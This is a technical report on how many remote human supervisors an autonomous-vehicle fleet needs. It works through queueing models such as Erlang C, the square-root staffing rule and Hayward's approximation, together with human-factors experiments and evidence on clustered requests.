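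In a study with human participants, Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models gave estimates that were too high, and that their own was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement on a different task. It also found that the new model's estimates are bounded after calibration for measurement error, while the older models' estimates are not. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), Perkins added a third experiment and extended the work to supervisors who command robots in groups. Group commands allow larger teams, but the supervisor sees less of each robot and has less control over it.

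These results appear to contradict the maze experiment, where the simple formula's estimate was too low when it used times from small teams. How well people judge the robots' ability helps explain the difference. People who intervene unnecessarily make the robots look less capable than they are, while people who trust the robots too much can make the formula's estimate look too high.

When a vehicle decides for itself when to call, its settings matter more than the supervisor's estimate.

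### The 70% ceiling

Planners often propose that supervisors should spend no more than about 70% of their time on requests. Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier works for the claim that people perform significantly worse above that level, but they did not test this in their own experiment. The figure comes partly from research on air traffic control. In 1978 Schmidt used simulations and a queueing model to compare the time controllers' tasks required with the time available, and found that average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain reported a similar decline in performance among people supervising autonomous vehicles.

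Longer delays at this level don't by themselves show a human limit, since the repair model predicts them too, even though it assumes a supervisor who never tires. In the case with a 19-minute neglect time, going from 14 machines to 16 raises utilisation from 66% to 74% and lengthens the mean wait by a third. If one person receives an unlimited stream of Poisson requests with exponential handling times, the mean wait at utilisation ρ is ρ/(1 − ρ) handling times, which is 1.9 at 65% and 3.0 at 75%. The wait already rises steeply in this range, but there is no threshold at 70%.

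The maze experiment also fits poorly with a fixed ceiling. People did best with four to six robots, when they were busy 84% to 90% of the time. With two robots they were already busy 74% of the time. But they worked in eight-minute sessions, with a $100 gift certificate for the highest scorer, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would perform in the seventh hour of a shift.

A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* also gives some support for a lower ceiling. Their simulated supervisor could manage ten robots if she was busy all the time, but total performance peaked when half of her time was free. She used some of the free time to help robots before their performance fell to the usual minimum. Whetten and colleagues caution that the 50% figure depends on the details of their model. A robotaxi that drives normally until it gets stuck would gain little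 from early help.

The experiment that led to the simulation gives better evidence that people feel the difference. Forty-eight participants searched for mines with simulated robots, either alone or in pairs that shared the robots. In the version with 14 robots, a "commander" also asked them a question every 12 to 13 seconds. Each person in a pair answered 42% more of these questions than a person working alone, and reported 27% less time pressure. But this spare capacity added little to the search. A pair found only about 31 mines, against 28 for one person, perhaps because most of the easy ones were gone.

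For the example fleet, a 70% ceiling would mean 72 supervisors (50/0.7, rounded up), however the requests arrive. That may be a reasonable allowance for breaks, paperwork and fatigue, but it does not guarantee short waits. The lone supervisor with 22 vehicles is at 69% utilisation, and her vehicles wait 3.3 minutes on average. The 70% figure is best treated as provisional, and an operator can check it by comparing supervisors' errors and handling times in quiet and busy hours.

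### Whether people slow down under load

If handling time rises when the centre is busy, so does the load, and a calculation based on quiet hours will be too low. The evidence for this is mixed. In the maze experiment, interactions became slightly shorter as teams grew, and choosing the next robot took about 1.7 seconds whatever the team size. The drone supervisors' interactions did not differ significantly in length between sessions with seven events and sessions with 13, though 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate slowdown.

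Olsen and Wood found that effort rose when people ran a larger number of slower robots. This suggests the opposite, but their measure could include monitoring. The maze researchers timed interactions more directly, from mouse activity.

None of these methods separately measures the time a person needs to get back into a problem after working on another. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation and say that their software couldn't detect it, because the software recorded when someone selected a drone but not when that person understood the situation. If a centre times whole requests, its measurements already include this time, at least at the load where it takes them.

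Crandall and Cummings estimated that participants did become less likely to serve the robot that most needed them as teams grew. In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues tried to remove this limit with software that learns from a person's choices among a few robots and then chooses for her when there are many. This limit should matter less where software assigns the requests.

### Requests that coincide

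These experiments provide the least evidence about surges in requests, which matter most for a clustered fleet. The maze displayed six objects at the start and revealed two more every minute, and the commander's questions came at nearly constant intervals. That pacing is good experimental practice because it gives every participant a similar task, but it removes the surges that a centre has to handle. The drone experiment compared seven events with 13. It didn't compare 13 events spread over half an hour with 13 in quick succession, so it can't separate the effect of clustering from that of having more to do.

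*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* gives one example of clustering. When people used the active display in the busier sessions, most of the time drones spent waiting came from a few large queues late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan coincided. The display was supposed to prevent such queues by pointing out future moments when several drones would need attention and suggesting that a target time be moved. But according to Cummings and Mitchell, people became fixated on perfecting the schedule and, while trying to smooth out later conflicts, failed to notice drones that needed them immediately.

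Another approach is to let the machines react to the queue. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots decide whether a problem is worth interrupting the supervisor. If it isn't, they carry on alone, which queueing theorists call balking. This cut the team's total idle time by up to 68% compared with a first-come, first-served queue that every robot joined. Robotaxis can also balk when they only need confirmation, but a vehicle that isn't allowed to move without an answer has to join the queue, however long it is.

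The repair model handles chance overlaps between independent machines, but its assumptions make a mass stall almost impossible. In the 20-machine case, all 20 would be stopped at once for an average of one minute in about 220 years. A power cut or a lost network connection can stop them all within seconds. A single supervisor who needs one minute per machine would then take 19 minutes to reach the last one, even working at the usual speed.

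## Staffing a shared centre when requests are independent

When supervisors share one queue, a vehicle waits only if all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of this when requests are independent. Erlang published it in 1917 for telephone exchanges, and many call centres still use it to plan staffing.

### The Erlang C model

In the Erlang C model, requests arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, and handling times are exponentially distributed with mean h. The m supervisors are interchangeable and take requests in order of arrival. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) describes Erlang C as the most basic queueing model for call centres, with one type of call, one type of server and callers who never give up. The offered load a = λh must be smaller than m, or the queue grows without limit.

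The derivation works like that of the machine-repair model, but P_n is now the share of time with n requests open, including those in the queue. New requests arrive at rate λ whatever n is. Supervisors close them at rate n/h while some of them are free, and at rate m/h once all are busy. Balancing the steps up and down gives

P_n = P_(n−1) × a/n up to n = m, and P_n = P_(n−1) × a/m beyond it.

The shares from m upwards form a geometric series, which adds up to P_0 × A, where

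A = a^m/m! × m/(m − a).

All the shares together must equal 1. The share of time with every supervisor busy is therefore

C(m, a) = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! + A).

The share of time that all supervisors are busy is also the probability that a request has to wait, because independent requests are equally likely to arrive at any moment. Clustered requests tend to arrive when others are already open, so more of them would have to wait.

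A request that has to wait does so for h/(m − a) on average. The mean wait over all requests, including those answered at once, is

W = C(m, a) × h/(m − a).

### Computing the delay probability

Most spreadsheets can't handle factorials above 170!, so planners compute the formula step by step. They start from B(0) = 1 and repeat

B(k) = a × B(k−1) / (k + a × B(k−1))

until k reaches m. Then, with ρ = a/m,

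C = B(m) / (1 − ρ × (1 − B(m))).

For the example fleet, with a load of 50, B(1) is 50/51 = 0.980 and B(2) is 0.961. B(68) is 0.00265, which gives a C of 0.00994, so just under 1% of requests wait with 68 supervisors. With 67, 1.4% wait, so 68 is the smallest number that meets a 1% target.

| Supervisors | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait, all requests | Mean wait of those that wait |
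|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 98% | 84% | 101 s | 120 s |
| 55 | 91% | 38% | 9 s | 24 s |
| 60 | 83% | 12% | 1.4 s | 12 s |
| 65 | 77% | 2.7% | 0.2 s | 8 s |
| 68 | 74% | 0.99% | 0.07 s | 6.7 s |

The same fleet needs 52 supervisors to bring the mean wait below a minute when they share a queue, and 137 when each serves only her own group of vehicles.

Assuming exponential handling times affects the predicted length of waits more than the number of staff needed to avoid them. A common approximation multiplies Erlang C's mean wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean. For exponential times, c is 1 and the mean wait is unchanged. For the earlier mixture of 95% short advice and 5% ten-minute remote driving, c² is about 6.7, so mean waits would be nearly four times as long as Erlang C predicts.

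### Requests that are lost or withdrawn

B(m) in the recursion is the Erlang B formula, which gives the probability that a request finds every supervisor busy when such requests are lost instead of queued. At a load of 50, a centre needs 64 supervisors to lose fewer than 1% of requests and 68 to delay fewer than 1%. The second figure is higher because supervisors must still handle queued requests later, whereas lost requests take up none of their time.

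Erlang B suits requests where late help is worthless. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) applies it to supervisors who watch automated cars merge onto a motorway. A merging car can't wait in a queue, so if no supervisor is free, it merges unsupervised.

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, estimated supervisors' load by simulating traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties, using road-sensor counts from one Wednesday in August 2018. In their model, a merge needs a supervisor if another vehicle could reach the merge point within five seconds. With a quarter of the vehicles automated and no communication between them, Los Angeles County needed 8 supervisors on average over the day but 32 at the busiest moment. A centre staffed for the daily average would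 have left many merges unsupervised, so they used request rates from the busiest hour in the Erlang B formula.

In the third model, Erlang A, requests join a queue but leave if they aren't answered within a certain time, called their patience. This describes a robotaxi that keeps driving and withdraws its request when it has solved the problem itself. The model is easy to calculate when average patience equals average handling time. Each open request then leaves at the same rate whether or not a supervisor is working on it, so the number of open requests follows a Poisson distribution with mean a. With 55 supervisors and a load of 50, 26% of requests would wait, compared with 38% under Erlang C. With 50 supervisors the queue would still stay finite, but about half of the requests would wait, and vehicles would withdraw 5.6% of all requests.

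A vehicle that is not allowed to move without an answer has no such patience limit, so Erlang C is the right model for it. If requests were withdrawn because the passenger had walked away or a tow truck had come, Erlang A would overstate the centre's performance. A fleet with both kinds of request could use Erlang C for all of them and accept having slightly more staff than it needs.

### The square-root rule

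A simple approximation shows how the required staff depends on the load. If the centre had unlimited supervisors, the number busy would follow a Poisson distribution with mean a and standard deviation √a. For a large load this is close to a normal distribution. The chance that m or more are busy is then about 1 − Φ(β), where β = (m − a)/√a and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rearranging gives the square-root rule:

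m ≈ a + β√a

The first term covers the average workload, and the second adds safety staffing to cover random variation. The fan-out estimate is the case where β = 0.

For a 1% chance that all supervisors are busy, β is 2.33. At a load of 50, the rule gives 50 + 2.33 × 7.07 = 66.5, or 67 supervisors. This is slightly too few, because the approximation assumes unlimited supervisors, so no request ever waits. In a real centre some requests queue and stay open longer, so all the supervisors are busy more often than the approximation predicts.

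In 1981 Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt worked out the correction for large centres. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) credits Erlang and the mathematician Jagerman with earlier studies of the same scaling. The derivation starts from the link between the two Erlang formulas:

C = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

As the load grows with β held fixed, ρ approaches 1 and 1 − ρ approaches β/√a. B is the Poisson probability of exactly m, divided by the probability of at most m. The former approaches φ(β)/√a, where φ is the normal density, and the latter approaches Φ(β). The √a terms cancel, which leaves

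C → 1 / (1 + β × Φ(β)/φ(β)).

The delay probability therefore approaches a value that depends only on β as the centre grows. Halfin and Whitt also proved that only a margin proportional to √a has this effect. If the centre keeps a fixed number of spare supervisors as it grows, almost every request will end up having to wait. Keeping a fixed percentage spare means that almost no requests wait, but the centre pays for more and more idle time.

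Setting the limit to 1% gives β = 2.38 instead of 2.33. The rule then gives 66.8 servers at a load of 50, which still rounds up to 67. The tutorial *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) compares the rounded rule with exact Erlang C and finds that they never differ by more than one server. It also cites a proof that the exact delay probability is never below the limit, so the limit can only underestimate the probability of delay. With β = 1, for example, the limit is 22.3%, while the exact figure is 27.0% with 10 servers and 23.8% with 100.

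Tighter delay targets require relatively few extra supervisors. At a load of 50, the exact Erlang C formula gives 61 supervisors for a 10% probability of delay, 68 for 1% and 74 for 0.1%.

An operator can also choose β by cost. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues minimise the combined cost of servers and waiting. If a waiting vehicle costs twice as much per hour as a supervisor, the cheapest option for the example fleet is 58 supervisors. About 19% of requests would wait, but the mean wait would be only three seconds. Staffing 68 would be cheapest only if a waiting vehicle cost at least 70 times as much per hour as a supervisor. A 1% target is therefore strict for a car that has stopped safely out of traffic, though easier to defend for one that blocks a fire engine.

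### Why larger centres need a smaller margin

Safety staffing grows with the square root of the load, so it shrinks as a share of the load. At a load of 500, the rule with β = 2.33 gives about 552 supervisors, and the exact answer is 555. The margin has fallen from about a third of the load to about a tenth.

| Vehicles on the road | Load | Supervisors for a 1% delay probability | Margin over the load | Vehicles per supervisor | Utilisation |
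|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 12 | 140% | 12.5 | 42% |
| 1,500 | 50 | 68 | 36% | 22 | 74% |
| 15,000 | 500 | 555 | 11% | 27 | 90% |

Each of these vehicles still needs two minutes of help once an hour. The ratio of vehicles to supervisors more than doubles only because the centre is larger, and it approaches the fan-out estimate of 30 without reaching it. A small operator that copies a large operator's ratio will therefore have too few supervisors, even if its vehicles are just as capable.

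Ten cities with 1,500 vehicles each would need 680 supervisors in separate centres but 555 in a shared one. A shared centre needs fewer because when one city is busy, another is usually quiet. In general, merging k equal centres divides the total safety staffing (the supervisors needed beyond the average workload) by √k.

Hickert and colleagues found the same effect in the three California counties, and the saving grew as they required higher reliability. Under the square-root rule, the number of staff saved is β times the sum of the square roots of the counties' loads minus the square root of their combined load, with the subtraction done first. A stricter reliability target raises β, which increases the saving.

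Human limits reduce this advantage. The 555 supervisors would be busy 90% of the time, and meeting the provisional ceiling of 70% would require 715. Above a load of about 40, meeting the ceiling takes more people than meeting the 1% target.

### Goodall's national estimate

The best-known application of Erlang C to remote supervision is Goodall's 2020 estimate for the United States. He assumed that every vehicle in the country drives itself and that they all share one pool of remote operators.

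He started with the distance Americans drive in each hour of a typical Friday. At an average speed of 45 km/h, that means 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. He used disengagements for the request rate and tried handling times of one, five and ten minutes.

Goodall set the target by reasoning that a vehicle should be left without help no more often than a human driver becomes incapacitated. He had no figures for drivers, so he used a US Federal Aviation Administration study that counted 50 medical events among airline pilots in six years, or 0.058 per 100,000 flight hours. He assumed 2.5 pilots per flight, which gives 2.32 × 10⁻⁷ events per pilot-hour. The request rate per vehicle multiplied by the probability that a request is delayed must not exceed this figure. At one request per 397 hours,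 at most about 1 in 11,000 requests can be delayed.

The table gives the total number of people employed, with enough for two twelve-hour shifts and for days off.

| Hours between requests | 1 minute per request | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |
| 44 (Waymo's disengagements, 2017) | 34,126 | 166,328 | 330,628 |
| 185 (GM Cruise's, 2018) | 8,452 | 40,298 | 79,676 |
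| 397 (Waymo's, 2018) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 878 | 1,658 |

Goodall concluded from the 397-hour row that 4,074 to 37,538 people could support all driving in the country, less than 1% of its 4.4 million professional drivers. Under the same assumptions, 72 to 356 people could support all of Uber's trips worldwide.

These totals depend almost entirely on the request rate and the handling time, and very little on the queueing model. In the five-minute case, the loads are about 5,311 by day and 3,715 by night. Staffing for those loads alone would require 18,052 employees, only 5% fewer than Goodall's 19,072.

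The request rates are now out of date. In 2018 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, reported 8,328 kilometres between disengagements. Hickert and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, or 4 to 8 kilometres. Those interventions were at least a thousand times as frequent per kilometre as the 2018 disengagements. At Goodall's 45 km/h, they would mean roughly six to eleven requests an hour, well above the top row of the table. Cruise's figures are dated too, but they show how far disengagement counts can understate the number of requests.

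The pilot standard is also debatable, because an incapacitated driver may crash, whereas a robotaxi that has stopped safely loses a few seconds. The standard makes more sense for a vehicle that needs someone to take over while it is moving, which is the case Goodall had in mind. For the example fleet, with one request per vehicle per hour, the standard would require 91 supervisors instead of 68.

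Tightening the service target adds proportionally more staff at a company's own centre than in a pool with thousands of people on duty, where safety staffing is a tiny part of the total. For a pool of that size, with five-minute requests once every 397 hours, Goodall found that tightening the target failure rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ raised the number of operators by only 6.3%. At a company centre with a load of 50, cutting the delay probability from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ raises the staff from 68 to 99, an increase of 46%.

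### A million extra vehicles

Goodall also tested the pool against a sudden emergency by adding a million automated vehicles to the busiest hour of each shift. This is a harder case than the evacuation of lower Manhattan on 11 September 2001, when more than a million people fled, most of them not by car. At the night peak, 57% of requests would wait, for an average of eight seconds. At the day peak, 16% would wait, for less than a second on average. At other hours the centre would have enough spare staff to meet its usual target.

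These waiting times are consistent with five-minute requests. Goodall describes the eight seconds as the average wait for vehicles in the queue, but his formula averages over all requests, including those answered immediately. Requests that have to wait would therefore wait about 14 seconds on average. Recalculating from his rounded inputs gives somewhat higher probabilities of delay, about 63% at night and 26% by day. If requests took ten minutes, the extra load would exceed the night shift's capacity, and the queue would grow by more than 500 requests an hour. After an hour, waits would still be below about a minute.

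The emergency looks manageable because each extra vehicle requests help at the usual rate, once every 397 hours. A million of them add about 2,500 requests an hour to the normal 44,600, an increase of less than 6%, so the scenario effectively tests a slightly larger fleet under ordinary conditions.

An attack or an earthquake would close roads, knock out traffic lights and put police officers at junctions, all of which make vehicles request help. If each of the million vehicles asked for help once within the hour, they would add about 22 times the normal volume. At five minutes each, those requests alone would occupy more than 83,000 people for the full hour, and the night shift has about 3,950 on duty.

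In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Goodall later considered a case of this kind, in which a government stops all automated traffic in a city. He estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the move in Boston at any moment. If all of them needed a remote driver at once, the country's 19,072 operators could not serve them, and no more than about 5,600 of those operators would be on duty.

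### Remote drivers who stay for the whole trip

Some companies want people to drive vehicles remotely from start to finish. Each request then lasts the whole trip, so a vehicle takes up far more of a person's time than one that only needs occasional advice, and one person can't serve dozens of vehicles. The savings come from not needing a driver while vehicles are parked, loading or waiting for customers.

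Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, modelled a ride-hailing service with fewer remote drivers than cars. When demand is low relative to the number of cars, the service can use far fewer drivers with little effect on customers. Fewer drivers can even improve service when demand is high, because the shortage always leaves some cars idle. With more idle cars around the city, the nearest is closer to the next customer, so the driver spends less time getting to the pick-up.

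The University of Minnesota's *Could remote drivers be the future of ride-hailing?* explains that the researchers considered both customers who leave if no car and driver are free and customers who wait. The result holds in both cases. It doesn't apply to a stranded robotaxi, because a supervisor who gives advice doesn't have to travel to the vehicle, and having fewer supervisors can only lengthen its wait.

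Freight offers more scope for sharing remote drivers because trucks spend much of the day at loading docks. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated truck tours in the Dutch province of South Holland. The average tour lasted 7.4 hours, including 3.7 hours of driving. The researchers assumed that remote drivers handle 1% of tours, need up to three minutes to take over a truck, and take the rest breaks that the law requires of truckers.

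With 0.6 remote drivers per truck, every tour finished on time. With 0.5, more than 90% did, and trucks waited 4 to 10 minutes on average. These results roughly match the offered load, since a truck that moves half the time needs 0.5 drivers on average. The extra 0.1 is safety staffing.

With 0.3 remote drivers per truck and a nine-hour shift, trucks that had to queue waited 85 minutes on average, although the drivers were occupied only 72% of the time. The 72% figure includes quiet hours after the morning peak, because the simulation ran until the last tour had finished. Madadi and colleagues found that 0.3 drivers per truck could work in a centre open around the clock, with average waits of 4 to 12 minutes, because departures were spread over the whole day.

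## Testing whether requests are independent

The figure of 68 supervisors for the example fleet holds only if its vehicles request help independently. An operator can check this in its own request log by comparing the variance of the request counts with their mean. The two are equal when requests are independent, so a variance well above the mean suggests that something makes vehicles request help at the same time.

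### Counting requests in a log

*Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) points out that the variance of the count still equals its mean when the rate changes over the day in a known way. But pooling counts from different times of day would make independent requests look clustered. If the example fleet's rate moved evenly between 15 and 35 requests a minute over the day, two-minute counts from the whole day would have a variance 3.7 times their mean, even with independent vehicles.

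To avoid this, the operator compares each window of time only with the same window on similar days:

1. List the time at which each vehicle sent its request, and count repeated requests from the same stop once.
2. Divide the day into windows about as long as the mean handling time, which is two minutes for the example fleet.
3. For each window, calculate the mean and variance of the count across comparable days, such as ordinary weekdays. If the number of vehicles on the road has changed, adjust for it.
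4. Divide the variance by the mean, and average the result over all windows in the period of interest.
5. Repeat with shorter and longer windows, such as ten seconds, ten minutes and an hour.

Statisticians call this ratio the index of dispersion, and an index above 1 indicates overdispersion. Suppose that on five Tuesdays the fleet sends 41, 55, 48, 62 and 44 requests between 8:00 and 8:02. The mean is 50 and the variance is 72.5, so the index is 72.5/50, or 1.45. The variance calculation divides by four instead of five because the mean comes from the same counts.

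Five counts give little evidence about whether requests are independent. For independent requests, the index has a standard error of about √(2/n), where n is the number of days minus one, so with five days the error is about 0.7. Averaging the index over all 720 two-minute windows in the day, using 20 weekdays of data, reduces the error to about 0.01. An average of 1.1 would then be clear evidence against independence, though the departure would be too small to matter much for staffing.

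Whether variation is predictable depends on what the operator knows when it sets the roster. If rain brings more requests and the operator can call in extra staff when rain is forecast, it should compare rainy days only with other rainy days. If it fixes shifts a month ahead, the same roster has to cover both rainy and dry days, so the test should include them together.

An index slightly below 1 is normal, because a vehicle receiving help can't send another request. A much lower value means something is spacing the requests out. *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand* (2015) cites studies of healthcare providers with appointment systems, where the variance is below the mean. Cabin checks on a fixed timetable could have the same effect in a robotaxi fleet.

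### Why the handling time sets the scale

If every request took exactly two minutes and none had to wait, the requests in progress at 9:00 would be those that arrived after 8:58. The number of busy supervisors would then vary exactly as the number of requests arriving in a two-minute period does. Hourly counts include requests that arrive too far apart to need a supervisor at the same time, and ten-second counts miss most of the requests that overlap.

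Longer and shorter windows are still useful because they show what kind of clustering the log contains. The table gives the index for four versions of the example fleet, each averaging 25 requests a minute. In two of the versions, the rate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 requests a minute.

| Window | Independent requests | Simultaneous groups of three | Rate changes every ten minutes | Rate changes once a day |
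|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 3 | 7.7 | 11 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 3 | 10.4 | 61 |

If the index is high even in the shortest windows and stays level in longer ones, this suggests that requests come in batches, with several vehicles calling at the same instant. If it starts near 1, rises and then levels off, requests come in bursts, and the window length at which it levels off indicates how long the bursts last. If it keeps rising in proportion to the window length, the rate of requests differs from day to day.

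*Scaling limits for infinite-server systems in a random environment* (2016) finds that when a rate changes at fixed intervals, the overdispersion depends on the length of the interval and how much the rate varies. In windows made up of whole intervals, the index is 1 plus the interval length times the variance of the rate, divided by the rate's mean. For the ten-minute case this is 1 + 10 × 25/25 = 11, which the third version approaches in long windows.

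With two-minute requests, the index at the relevant time scale is 3 in the last version. If each request took ten minutes, it would be 11 for the same log. An operator that measured only hourly counts would find an index of 61 and wrongly conclude that it needed a huge reserve.

### Peakedness and the general staffing rule

Handling times vary, so no single window length fits every request. Telephone engineers avoid this problem by using peakedness, z. They imagine a centre with unlimited supervisors, where every request gets help immediately, and divide the variance of the number of requests in progress by its mean. Peakedness is 1 for Poisson arrivals. If all requests take the same time h, it equals the index of dispersion in windows of length h.

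An operator can calculate peakedness from its log by treating each request as open from the moment the vehicle sent it until its recorded handling time has passed. It then counts the open requests every minute or so. The variance of these counts across comparable days, divided by their mean, gives z, the same ratio used for the index of dispersion.

The replay also detects dependence between handling times, which a count of arrivals would miss. For example, every request may take longer than usual during a power cut. *The Impact of Dependent Service Times on Large-Scale Service Systems* shows that such dependence changes the variance of the number in service, though not its average, and therefore changes the staff required.

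The staffing rule follows as it did for independent requests, except that the number busy with unlimited supervisors now has variance z × a instead of a. If that number is still roughly normally distributed, the rule becomes

m ≈ a + β√(z × a).

When z = 1, this is the square-root rule. Peakedness multiplies safety staffing by √z and does not change the first term, so a peakedness of 4 doubles safety staffing.

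In *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023) give the same rule in the form of the mean plus β standard deviations of the number of arrivals in one handling time. They apply it to exponential handling times, for which using that number in place of the number of requests in progress is exact only if the arrivals are Poisson. Replaying the log avoids this approximation.

Like the square-root rule, this rule ignores the queue and so gives slightly too few supervisors. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* notes that square-root rules have still given accurate results, but the error grows with peakedness.

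### Hayward's approximation

A more careful estimate comes from a method that W. S. Hayward devised around 1959 for blocked telephone calls. *Congestion in Blocking Systems* (1980) calls it "especially simple but surprisingly accurate". Hayward divided both the load and the number of servers by the peakedness, then used the ordinary Erlang B formula:

probability of blocking ≈ B(m/z, a/z).

Virtamo's lecture notes, *Overflow traffic*, derive this by replacing the clustered calls with fewer, larger ones. Suppose the replacement calls are Poisson, with load a′, and each occupies c servers. The mean number of occupied servers is then a′ × c, and the variance is a′ × c². To match the real traffic, the mean must equal a and the variance must equal z × a. Dividing the variance equation by the mean equation gives c = z, so a′ = a/z. A centre with m servers has room for m/z of the larger calls. Utilisation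 stays at a/m, but the equivalent centre is smaller, so random variation affects it more.

An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) has 24 circuits, a mean load of 21 and a variance of 31.5. The peakedness is 31.5/21 = 1.5, and dividing the circuits and the load by it gives an equivalent system with 16 circuits and a load of 14. Erlang B then gives a blocking probability of 11%, compared with 8% if the calls were independent.

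A backup centre is a more demanding test. Suppose a main centre with a load of 50 has only 50 supervisors and passes on any request that arrives when they are all busy. The backup centre's load averages just 5.2, but its requests are clustered in the periods when the main centre is full. A formula in Virtamo's notes gives them a peakedness of 3.8, even though the original requests were independent. If requests that arrive when the backup centre is also full are lost, it needs 21 supervisors to lose fewer than 1% of those passed on. Hayward's approximation gives 20. Treating the requests as Poisson gives only 12, so a company that moves work between centres when one is overloaded would seriously understaff its backup centre by making that assumption.

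A centre where vehicles wait can use Erlang C with the same rescaled numbers, but the results are rougher because Hayward's method was not designed for this case. When m/z is not a whole number, a planner can interpolate between the delay probabilities for the whole numbers on either side.

| Peakedness | Staff from the general rule (β = 2.33) | Staff from rescaled Erlang C, 1% delay probability |
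|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 68 |
| 2 | 74 | 77 |
| 3 | 79 | 83 |
| 5.3 | 88 | 95 |
| 10 | 103 | 115 |

The two estimates diverge because the equivalent centre gets smaller as peakedness rises. At a peakedness of 10 its load is only 5, and the normal approximation behind the general rule works poorly at that size. A cautious planner would use the higher estimate.

Both methods use only the load and the peakedness, but according to *Congestion in Blocking Systems*, peakedness does not generally describe traffic completely. The three clustered versions of the example fleet all have a peakedness near 3 with two-minute requests, so both methods would give each version about 80 supervisors. But a centre can clear three simultaneous requests within minutes, whereas a busy day keeps it short of staff until midnight.

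### How little correlation it takes

Common causes can have a large effect on the total number of stopped vehicles even when they are hard to see in individual vehicles. In the example fleet, if help is always immediate, each vehicle is stopped for a fraction p = 1/30 of the time. If a vehicle counts as 1 while it is stopped and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p). For N independent vehicles, the variances add, so the total has variance Np(1 − p).

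If every pair of vehicles has the same correlation, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a further correlation × p(1 − p). The total variance is therefore

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × correlation).

With 1,500 vehicles, a correlation of 0.003 multiplies the variance by 1 + 1,499 × 0.003 = 5.5, raising it from 48 to 266. Peakedness is then 266/50 = 5.3, and the centre needs 88 to 95 supervisors instead of 67 or 68.

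The correlation is hard to detect by comparing only two of these vehicles. When one is stopped, the chance that the other is also stopped is 3.6%, compared with 3.3% if they were independent. Over 1,000 hours of driving, they would be stopped together for about 72 minutes instead of 67. Detecting a correlation of 0.003 between two vehicles takes roughly 440,000 independent observations, since the standard error of a correlation is about one over the square root of their number. At one observation every two minutes, that would take 20 months of continuous driving. Counts for the whole fleet would reveal the correlation within a day or so, because they include more than a million pairs.

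The correlation also limits the savings from a larger fleet. With 15,000 vehicles and the same correlation between every pair, the general rule gives 847 supervisors, more than the 555 that Erlang C gave for independent requests. Most of the variation is then shared by the whole fleet, so it grows in proportion to the number of vehicles rather than to its square root.

Vehicles in different cities probably have less in common than vehicles on the same streets. Virtamo notes that the variances of independent sources add up. If ten cities with 1,500 vehicles each had a correlation of 0.003 within each city and none between cities, a shared centre would need about 620 supervisors. An operator considering a shared centre should therefore check whether its cities are busy at the same times. Busy periods caused by weather or local power cuts might be independent across cities, but those caused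 by a software update sent to every vehicle would not be.

### Evidence from call centres

No operator of an autonomous fleet appears to have published a time-stamped request log. The best available measurements are from services that take requests from people.

In *Scaling and Modeling of Call Center Arrivals*, Zhang, Hong and Zhang (2014) studied a large US bank's call centre in July 2001. They left out weekends and public holidays, which follow a different pattern, and counted the calls in each ten-minute period of the remaining 21 days. For each period they compared the mean and variance across days, much as in the procedure above. The variance was far above the mean and grew as the mean to the power 1.63. The fit was close (R² = 0.99), and other months in 2001 and 2002 gave similar results.

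The exponent would be 1 if calls were independent. If a single random factor made some days busier than others by a given percentage, the exponent would approach 2 at high call volumes. An exponent of 1.63 means that the index of dispersion rises as the mean to the power 0.63, so it is about four times as high when call volume is ten times as high. If requests from a fleet followed the same pattern, an operator who measured the index at night or averaged it over the day would badly underestimate the fleet's peak-hour needs. Hong and colleagues later found a weaker version of the pattern in calls to New York City's 311 line.

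Zhang and colleagues caution that their regression isn't rigorous and that the exponent depends on the length of the counting period. They also didn't match that period to the length of a call, so their figures can't be used directly in the staffing rule.

*Modeling Daily Arrivals to a Telephone Call Center* lists a variance above the mean and correlation between different periods of the same day among the essential features that empirical studies had found in call-centre data. The correlation helps explain the extra variance. If the morning is busier than expected, the afternoon may be too, and a supervisor can use this to decide when to call in staff.

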